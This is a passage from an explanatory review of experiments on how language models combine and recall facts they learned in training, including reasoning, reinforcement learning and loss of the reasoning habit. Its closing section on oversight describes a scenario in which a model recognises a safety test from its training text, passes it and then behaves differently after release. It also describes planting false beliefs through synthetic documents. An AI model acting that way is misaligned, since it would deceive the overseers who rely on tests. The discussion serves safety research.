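Balesni and colleagues' main training set contained some answers with written steps and some without. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the use of written steps more systematically in *Knowledge Manipulation*, a companion to the biography experiments. They took a model that had learned varied biographies and could give almost anyone's birth date or field of study, then fine-tuned it on questions that require a small operation on those facts, such as whether someone was born in an even month. For other questions, they gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked whether one person's field was luckier than another's, or by how much.

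Some models trained only on answers without hints. Others trained on data in which half of the answers came after a hint that stated the relevant facts ("Communications; Music."), and they learned to write or skip the hint when instructed. The table shows accuracy for people whose questions were not in the training set, after training on questions about 50,000 other people.

| Question | Guessing | Trained on bare answers, answers directly | Trained with hints, answers directly | Trained with hints, writes hint first |
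|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Luckiness of field, remainder after dividing by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Whose field is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Hints in the training data hardly helped unless the model also wrote them when tested. The model could learn to answer the birth-month question directly, but that question only requires sorting 12 months into two groups, and the model still needed tens of thousands of examples to do it well. With 10,000 people, direct answers were right 75.9 per cent of the time. Comparing fields was far harder. In a larger version of the experiment, direct answers were barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million examples.

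When the model wrote a hint, nearly all of its errors came from recalling the wrong fact. For example, after training on 10,000 people, it wrote the right birth month 91.0 per cent of the time. If it had answered correctly whenever the month was right and guessed whenever it was wrong, it would have scored 95.5 per cent. Its actual score was 94.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on plain retrieval questions beforehand made almost no difference to its direct answers.

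A model can need a written step even to recall part of a single fact. A model that could recite "October 2, 1996" often failed when asked for the year alone, because the year always came after the month and day in its training text.

In an additional experiment, Balesni and colleagues tested a model that had trained on bare answers and then wrote out steps at test time, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not do. When they removed the worked answers from the training set, Llama still recalled the single facts but became much worse at two-hop questions with a chain of thought. Removing all the two-hop examples had a similar effect. Direct answers stayed at chance with every training set. The table combines results from the two papers, and those from Allen-Zhu and Li are for the comparison of fields.

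| Answers in the training data | Direct answer at test time | Written steps at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Without steps | Balesni and colleagues: chance. Allen-Zhu and Li: 53.9% | Balesni and colleagues: much worse than after training with steps |
| Some with steps | Balesni and colleagues: chance. Allen-Zhu and Li: 55.0% | Balesni and colleagues: high. Allen-Zhu and Li: 99.6% |

The results in the right-hand column probably depend on what the model could do before fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models had never seen written reasoning, so they had to learn it from the hints. GPT-4 needed no such training. It failed many questions of this kind about real people when answering directly, but got them right after writing out the relevant dates. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which should make worked steps in the fine-tuning data less necessary.

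### Why the middle item gets lost

Balesni and colleagues suspect the model learns the middle item in two forms that don't match. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to form a hidden state that produces the name "Hay" as output. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to find a city when it receives the name as input. To answer without written steps, the model would have to use the output form as an input, and neither sentence trains it to do that. Writing the name solves the problem because it turns the output into an input token.

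Experiments on small models trained from scratch support this account, but also show that a model can learn to combine facts without written steps if training continues long enough. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 40,000 random facts, each stating a relation between two of about 2,000 made-up items. The training set contained all of these facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations of 95 per cent of them. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised the training set but answered at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations correctly. When the researchers kept training for around 50 times as long, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking.

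The researchers attribute the delay to how much the model has to store. Memorising every fact and combination takes about 314,000 entries. A model that looks up one fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which gradually pushes the model towards the more compact solution. The more combinations the training set contained per fact, the sooner the model switched. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished memorising the training set. Adding more facts and combinations in the same proportion did not change how soon it switched.

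But even after two million training steps, the model never learned to combine the remaining 5 per cent of facts, which had appeared in training only individually. Wang and colleagues infer that the upper layers store a copy of a fact only if it was the second step in some training example.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed this by testing the two positions separately. A fact that the model had seen only on its own worked as the first step but not as the second. They also measured the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues had proposed, by comparing the hidden state for a middle item just after the model had looked it up with the hidden state for the same item when the model read it in a prompt. The cosine similarity was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

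They then made the model pass its hidden states through the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup used the same weights as the first. The similarity rose to 0.81. The looped model answered 97 per cent of questions correctly when only the second fact was one seen only on its own in training, and 84 per cent when both were. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also reports that looped models learn invented three-hop questions faster than ordinary models do.

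These results make the complete failure in Balesni and colleagues' experiment less surprising. Their training set had only one two-hop fact for every two single facts about the demonstrated couples, and the models trained on it once. Each birthplace in the test had appeared in training only as a single fact, never as the second step of a two-hop fact. By contrast, the creator of Scala has probably appeared as a second step many times in pre-training text.

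### What pre-training contributes

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned the pre-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on invented facts that could supply either the first or the second step of a two-step inference. From "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can infer that people in his city speak Japanese. From "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", it can infer who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the position of the right one, where 0 is best and guessing would give about 9.5. They also repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen.

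| Frozen layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the facts themselves perfectly in the first three rows. So a model can answer direct questions about a fact and still store it in layers where a particular inference can't use it. With no layers frozen, fine-tuning stored the facts in both sets of layers. The measure is more lenient than accuracy, and the effect appeared only at certain learning rates.

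Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use stored facts when it sees a consequence of something it already knows. To test this, they invented a new kind of inference by assigning an animal to each city, so that if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, then he "wug" the tiger. Models that trained on the facts before the consequences, or on both mixed together, could later draw the same inference about new people. Models that saw the consequences first learned the training text equally well but did much worse at this, because a model that doesn't yet know the fact can only memorise the consequence.

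The ability was also partly separable from the facts it was learned on. The researchers took the weight change from the second phase of training, when the model learned the consequences, and added it to a model that had learned different facts about the same names. The average rank of the right consequence of those different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the weight change from a model trained on the consequences alone improved it only to 8.38.

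OLMo could use a new fact as the second step without ever having seen it in that role, which doesn't fit the small-model account very well. Perhaps this was possible because Tokyo, the middle item, was familiar, so the model already had a representation of it that works as both output and input. Scala was also familiar, but Hay was not. None of these experiments varies only the familiarity of the middle item.

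Familiarity can't be strictly necessary, though. In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment, the middle item was an invented country's invented capital, and Llama still answered most two-hop questions without written steps after training on text that only implied the facts. The passages about coloured cities may have supplied the missing practice, since recalling a capital internally and using it to find a colour is close to answering a two-hop question. Even after training on plain statements, Llama's results were far better than those for invented couples, where direct answering failed completely.

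Other attempts to train the intermediate step directly have worked better than Balesni and colleagues' attempt. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports accuracy close to that of a chain of thought on two-hop questions about facts from the fine-tuning data. Large models also may not look up the facts in a strict order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that the surrounding text can activate the later fact in early layers, giving a tentative indication of the answer.

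### Larger and newer models

Newer models are much better at combining facts from pre-training without written steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions whose parts are unlikely to occur together in training text, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (radon, because he died at 86). A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

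| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. Later models also weren't always better, since Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted any response returned with reasoning as wrong, but he might have missed some hidden reasoning.

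Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute before it answers. It raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 per cent and its three-hop score from 18 to 34 per cent. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. So extra text can help even if it states no intermediate result, though these models were still far from reliable with it.

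*ImplicitHop* (2026) compared how well 15 open models combine facts from the prompt and facts from memory with reasoning switched off. Detkov, Karish and colleagues built chains of facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. For the memory test, they used only chains in which the model could answer a question about each fact separately. For the prompt test, they replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. The table gives the range for the three leading models, from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

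| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | – |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

Accuracy from memory was already at most 12 per cent on questions that required four facts. When the prompt stated the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, they answered 36 to 71 per cent of six-fact questions correctly.

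Putting facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them, either. When the prompt instead listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same three models named a neighbour of a given point almost every time, but named a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. The two-connection task is harder than following a chain because the model also has to rule out shorter routes.

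Smaller models can fail on much simpler prompts. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported on dozens of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens and tested before any fine-tuning. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. The best models, 8-billion-parameter transformers, were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

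Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pre-training, so that a model's internal states adapt to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. Feng and colleagues' results on training order are compatible with this, since mixing facts with their consequences worked but putting the consequences first did not.

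## Reasoning before answering from trained-in knowledge

When a fine-tuned model can recall two facts but can't combine them directly, it usually succeeds if it writes the first one down. Written reasoning might therefore replace inference augmentation, in which a model works out conclusions in advance for the training text. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two and found that reasoning did better on questions a model can answer by chaining facts. Reasoning also worked on a second set of facts for which nobody had generated conclusions, where augmentation gave no gain. It helped much less with strictly reversed questions.

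### Teaching a model to reason from stored facts

Chaudhry and colleagues started with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that already reasons in writing before it answers, and trained it in three stages.

First, they fine-tuned it on 7,140 documents about 350 invented categories, arranged in 50 hierarchies of seven. The documents were much like the articles about gruds and abmes. The model also learned a second set of categories of the same size, with different names and some different kinds of properties, such as what a category can do. The researchers mixed in Gemini's original instruction and reasoning data so that the model would keep its existing abilities.

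Next, a separate teacher model wrote example reasoning for ten questions. It had the correct answers but had to write as if it were discovering them. It could use only the kind of recall that fine-tuned models are good at. When reasoning about France, for instance, it could recall facts that have France as their subject, but not a sentence that begins with the Eiffel Tower. If this didn't lead to the answer, the teacher had to propose other candidates and check what it recalled about each. The researchers discarded examples that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned Gemini on the rest.

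The last stage was reinforcement learning on 974 questions about the first set of facts. Some questions covered facts stated in the documents, and others covered facts that had to be inferred from them. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and the training program rewarded correct answers. The last two stages did not use the second set of facts.

The researchers compared the result with plain fine-tuning, with fine-tuning on text that included added inferences, and with a model that had all the documents in its prompt. Reinforcement learning can improve factual accuracy even without written reasoning, so they also applied it to the first two of these. This raised their scores considerably, and the main comparisons use these improved versions.

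The models had to list every correct answer to a question, which is harder than choosing between statements, as in Lampinen and colleagues' tests. The score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the listed answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right answers that the model listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a question has six correct answers and a model lists four answers, three of them correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

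Chaudhry and colleagues present their results mainly as charts, which the table summarises in words. "Chained facts" covers syllogisms, reversals that a model can reach through other facts, and questions about a category with only one fact in the training text.

| Test | Augmentation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First set, chained facts | Well below reasoning | Well above augmentation |
| First set, strict reversals | Best of the trained models | Below augmentation |
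| Second set, chained facts | No better than plain fine-tuning | Similar to the first set |
| Second set, strict reversals | No better than plain fine-tuning | Above augmentation, well below documents in the prompt |

On some of the chained questions, including syllogisms, reasoning before answering did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt. For example, to conclude that gruds are warm-blooded, the model can write that gruds are abmes and then recall that abmes are warm-blooded. Each step uses a fact in the order the model learned it.

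Augmentation did better only on strict reversals in the first set, probably because the generated text contained the exact statements being tested. The advantage disappeared on the second set, which supports the objection that augmentation supplies answers without teaching the model to draw conclusions. Reasoning carried over to new facts, but the second set has the same depth and branching as the first, so the experiment doesn't show that it would carry over to a different kind of problem.

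In this experiment, reasoning replaced the added conclusions but not the varied training text, since the first stage still used about 20 documents for every category, along with question-answer pairs. Each step of the reasoning requires the model to recall a fact when given its subject, and the models in the biography experiments could rarely do this after training on only one version of each biography. The comparison didn't test the fine-tuned model's reasoning without the second and third stages, so it's unclear how much those stages added to Gemini's existing ability to reason.

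### A reversed question, step by step

The researchers also tested strict reversals on the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. For 60 of the 120 people, the training text always put the name first. The researchers used 30 of these people for reinforcement learning and tested the model on the other 30. They had also trained the model to produce a random name from the dataset when asked for one, because it had seen these names only at the start of a description and might otherwise never have proposed them.

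In one successful example, the question describes a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken and asks for the name. The model's reasoning goes as follows:

1. It proposes Cassidy Hammond, recalls that this person designed a floating city, and rejects the name.
2. It does the same with more than 20 others, including a hoverboard racer, an astronaut and the composer of an underwater symphony.
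3. It proposes Dominic Mullins, recalls the description of the free-diver, and finds that it matches the question.
4. It checks several more people, including a free-diver who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and then answers "Dominic Mullins".

The model goes from name to description, the direction it learned, for one name after another until a description fits. It never retrieves the name from the description. This works only if the model generates the right name and then recalls the right description for it.

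Both steps are unreliable. The model returns several times to people it has already rejected, so it could easily miss someone. It also credits two people with the same series of mystery novels and two others with unearthing the same ancient city. Such a mistake about Dominic Mullins would have led it to reject the right answer, and a mistake about someone else could have led it to accept a wrong one.

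Plain fine-tuning failed on these questions even with 16 attempts. With reasoning, the model did clearly better, and its chance of finding the name rose with more attempts. But its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, well below what it achieved with the documents in its prompt, where it could read the name next to the description. Extra attempts are also of limited use unless someone can tell which answer is right. Searching thousands of names would be much harder than searching these 120, unless the description narrowed down the candidates.

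### Keeping the test answers out of the rewarded reasoning

Reinforcement learning could have leaked the answers in a less obvious way. The reward depends only on the final answer, but the update makes everything in a successful response more likely, including the reasoning. Suppose the model happened to write a correct conclusion about the second set of facts while answering a question about the first. If its final answer was right, training would reinforce that conclusion too, and the model might later recite it instead of working it out.

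To prevent this, Chaudhry and colleagues started their prompts with a different phrase for each set. The model then considered only categories from that set, so the second set never came up in the rewarded reasoning. The first set's test answers could still appear in that reasoning, so the results on the second set are stronger evidence.

The researchers did not take this precaution with the celebrities. The test names were never the correct answer during the second and third stages, but they could have come up as rejected candidates. The researchers think this made little difference, because accuracy on a single attempt was close to accuracy on strict reversals in the second set. A rejected candidate would also usually appear with the name first, an order the model had already learned.

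### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning helps with syllogisms because it lets models chain facts together, but it also helps with questions that need only one fact. In tests on Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and reverse questions.

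In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They tested three models, with reasoning switched on and off, on two sets of 1,000 questions about real facts, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. With reasoning on, every model was more likely to give the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning did not clearly help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, though there were fairly few multi-step questions.

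One explanation is that reasoning, like the filler in the two-hop tests, gives the model more computation before it has to answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, the model answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly with reasoning switched off and 26.2 per cent with this filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised its accuracy from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

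Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning matters too. The model's reasoning on these questions rarely contains a derivation, but it often mentions related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with the facts than with filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

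For example, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the prompt listed the other kings, but it named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length instead. The researchers call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people. The model could also have simply counted, since a list of nine kings makes it easier to name the next one.

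Recalled facts can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in its own earlier reasoning. They then compared reasoning with only correct facts to reasoning with at least one false fact.

| Questions | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

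Part of this gap could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. But when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still less likely to succeed. Even this doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because both could result from the model starting on the wrong track.

They estimate that using only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. The method isn't very practical, since a system that can check every fact with a web search could usually look up the answer instead. But the gains suggest that training could reward correct facts in the reasoning as well as correct answers.

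### Training models to recall facts

Developers mostly train models to reason on mathematics and code, which may not teach them to recall facts well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that reason by default. The phrase raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points. It slightly lowered three models' mathematics scores but raised GPT-5.2's from 90.4 to 91.6 per cent.

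They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the original model's reasoning, keeping only examples that had led to correct answers.

| Questions | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
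|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gains on other datasets were much smaller, and there was almost no gain on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. Exact match rose far more, from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent on TriviaQA, so formatting accounts for much of that increase.

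The model's reasoning didn't look any better after training. It grew slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average. When the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often just stated the right answer sooner, so some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can improve recall without written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.5 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent on Natural Questions. The average relative gain across models and datasets was about 27 per cent, more than the models gained before this training when prompted to reason step by step.

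The training seems to have made existing knowledge easier to produce rather than adding new facts. With up to 256 attempts, the original models could find most of the answers that the trained models gave on their first attempt. Ma and Hewitt did not include a model trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, so their results can't separate better reasoning from this more general effect. Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison can separate the two, because they also used reinforcement learning on the models they trained without reasoning.

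*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained recall and reasoning in separate stages. The model receives a question and up to ten short facts from a search, none of which contains the answer. In the first stage, it writes more facts that might connect them. A frozen copy of the original model then answers from the enlarged list, and the model being trained earns a reward if the answer is right. In the second stage, the model reasons and answers by itself.

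The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning. Both used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the questions require several facts.

| Questions | Original model, direct answer | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.2% | 33.5% | 35.5% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 31.9% | 43.4% |
| MuSiQue | 13.4% | 15.8% | 20.4% |

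Practice in writing out facts apparently made the later training on reasoning more effective, especially on HotpotQA. The advantage was smaller on other datasets, where the method averaged 38.9 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for prompting the untrained model to recite relevant passages before answering.

Ying and colleagues also tested the model on 2WikiMultihopQA without the search results, so it had to write the connecting facts given only the question. Accuracy rose from 24.2 per cent before training to 30.1 per cent after, and almost all of the gain came from the first stage.

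Another model classified more than 80 per cent of the added facts as impossible to derive from the search results. The researchers conclude that these facts came from the trained model's weights, but invented facts could be classified the same way. The reward also doesn't prevent the trained model from guessing the answer and listing it as a fact, which the frozen model then only has to copy.

### When training rewards false statements

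Reinforcement learning can also teach a model its own mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found false statements in reasoning that had led to correct, and therefore rewarded, answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and tracked whether the model became more likely to choose the false statement as training continued.

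Across two datasets, six open models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. The effect was somewhat larger for facts the models had recently learned through extra training on articles and stories. The increase is modest, but roughly 25 to 55 per cent of the sentences in the reasoning contained false statements. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would repeat such a statement unprompted, though the models also assigned the statements a higher probability as free text.

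Models learned false statements almost equally well whether or not the reasoning went on to correct them. For the generate-and-check method, the example reasoning that Chaudhry and colleagues used in their second stage deliberately includes confident mistakes followed by corrections, to teach the model to check itself. The model might therefore learn some of the mistakes too, although nobody has measured this in their experiment.

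The effect was strongest for difficult questions, possibly because of how training weights the model's answers. The model answers each question several times, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right and earns a reward of 1, its weight is about 2.6. If six are right, each has a weight of about 0.6. A lucky correct answer to a hard question, including any false statements in its reasoning, therefore influences the model much more than a correct answer to an easy one.

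### Losing the habit of reasoning

Adding knowledge to a reasoning model can also stop it from reasoning. Most fine-tuning data has no reasoning before the answers, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to skip the reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning. They measured how often the models still wrote complete, non-empty reasoning before answering.

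The training data came in two versions. One kept the markers that normally enclose the reasoning but left nothing between them, and the other omitted the markers. The table shows how often each model still reasoned after training, on chemistry and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Chemistry, empty space | Chemistry, no markers | Mathematics, empty space | Mathematics, no markers |
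|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0% | 0% | 60% | over 60% |
| Llama-R1 (8B) | 71% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Nemotron (7B) | 0% | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | about 60% | about 60% | 80% | 45% |

A model's default format was not always the safer one. Qwen3 and Nemotron stopped reasoning altogether even as their accuracy on the chemistry questions kept improving, to between 50 and 57 per cent, so accuracy would not have revealed the loss of reasoning.

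The harm was clearer in mathematics. With the empty space, Qwen3 answered 80 per cent of the problems correctly after training, but 98 per cent of those on which it still reasoned. This implies that it got only about half of the others right. Those may have been harder problems, but the researchers' explanation is that the model could still reason well but did so less often. Losing the habit would be particularly harmful for newly learned facts, because a model often needs written steps to combine or reverse them.

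A simple remedy is to leave the empty reasoning space in the training data but exclude it from the loss, so that the model is not trained to leave it empty. With this change, Qwen3 and Nemotron continued to reason on almost all the mathematics and code problems, and they reasoned on chemistry questions much more often than without it. Llama-R1 reasoned on 62 per cent of the chemistry questions. When GPT-5 mini wrote the missing reasoning for the training data instead, Llama-R1 reasoned nearly every time, but Olmo 3 produced complete reasoning on only 22 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 69 per cent when the loss ignored the empty space. In most of its failures, Olmo 3 started reasoning but broke off partway.

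How a model learned to reason also affects how easily it loses that ability. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 579 worked mathematics solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions, once each. Both then solved about 95 per cent of new problems. The first copy's accuracy fell to 86.0 per cent after a single pass over ordinary instructions, and to 22.5 per cent after a harsher round of training on answers alone. The second copy stayed at about 95 per cent both times. So did a third copy, trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first but with a new solution almost every time. The harm therefore came from repeating identical solutions, not from having few problems.

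A harsh round of instruction training had reduced the first copy's accuracy to 59.3 per cent, but five small updates on a total of 160 new worked solutions restored nearly all of the loss. In a gentler round, using the original solutions for 6.25 per cent of each batch prevented any loss.

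## What the findings mean for overseeing models

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of imaginary chatbots because they were worried that safety tests could be unreliable. Papers, code and online posts about the tests developers run before release can end up in the training text of later models. A model that can act on facts from its training text could use what it has learned about a test while taking it, even if the prompt never mentions the test. It might then pass the test and behave differently after release.

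### Tests described in the training text

Berglund and colleagues call the broader ability situational awareness. A model has it if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like itself, can recognise whether it is being trained, tested or used, and applies this knowledge to itself. A model could meet the first two conditions without the third, just as a man with amnesia could read an article about a man who needs daily medication and not take any because he doesn't realise the article is about him.

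Test questions sometimes leak into training data, and a model can then memorise the answers. A leak is harder to spot when the data contains only a description of the test, which the model has to connect to an unlabelled example. The chatbot experiments are a small version of this second kind of leak. Even a perfect score on them would not show that a model is dangerous, because the feared scenario also requires goals that conflict with the developers' and the ability to plan far ahead, and the experiments test neither.

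An experiment that uses only one wording may understate a model's ability to use facts it learned in training. GPT-3 seemed to lack this ability until it was trained on paraphrases. Real pre-training text is more like the paraphrases, because many people describe a well-known test in their own words. Berglund and colleagues say their small, uniform training sets might hide some of a model's ability. They add that a larger and more mixed training set could also make the task harder, because the model would have to retrieve the right description from more stored text.

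### Which statements a model adopts

Real training text also contains outdated or wrong claims about AI systems. In Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could learn which of two sources to trust. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also included an unsourced description that matched one outlet's. An outlet's reliability is the share of unsourced descriptions that matched its own. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

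| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When the source TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it 92 per cent of the time, so it mostly adopted the more reliable source's claims instead of matching the proportions in the data. It did this without paraphrases, but it only had to recall a description. Early attempts to make a model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive. In Experiment 3, descriptions in the training text changed what a model later discovered during reinforcement learning.

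General statements can also influence predictions about cases they don't mention. *Tell, Don't Show* (2023) gives the example of a model trained on weather reports up to 2023 and on statements about climate change. When asked for a weather report for 2050, the model could continue the pattern of the old reports or take the statements into account. In tests on weather and on demographic features, the statements clearly and systematically affected the predictions of both GPT-3 and Llama 2. Further experiments ruled out that the models were only matching words in the prompt to words in the statements.

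### Implanting a belief with varied documents

Researchers also use this effect deliberately. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and another model trains on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) lists several uses for this method. Researchers can study how a model behaves in a situation they can't stage, check whether an auditing method detects a planted belief, or replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true.

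Slocum and colleagues, who planted the false baking temperature, started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. For each claim in the main experiments, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with the model they mostly used.

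The trained models applied most of the 24 false claims when coding, reasoning about consequences and making rough numerical estimates. Models given a persuasive statement of a claim in their prompt did so too, but they often abandoned the claim when challenged. The trained models usually kept it, even when told that their training had included something false or when another model argued against it over four turns. Putting a fact in the prompt is often the better way to get a model to use it, but training produced the more stable belief.

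Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of lengthening a model's reasoning, and none consistently weakened the false beliefs they had implanted. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but it still settled on 450 °F.

With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked directly about the claim, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim to something else. An evaluation made up only of direct questions would miss most of the benefit of variety. Repetition was less harmful than in the chatbot experiments. For the more plausible claims, using far fewer distinct documents and repeating them more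 often did not weaken the belief. But for one implausible claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80 to 50 per cent.

### How deep the beliefs go

Plausibility is the main limit. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four kinds, and in one experiment implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. They then trained linear probes on the model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training.

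| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probes tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | For two of five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
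| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

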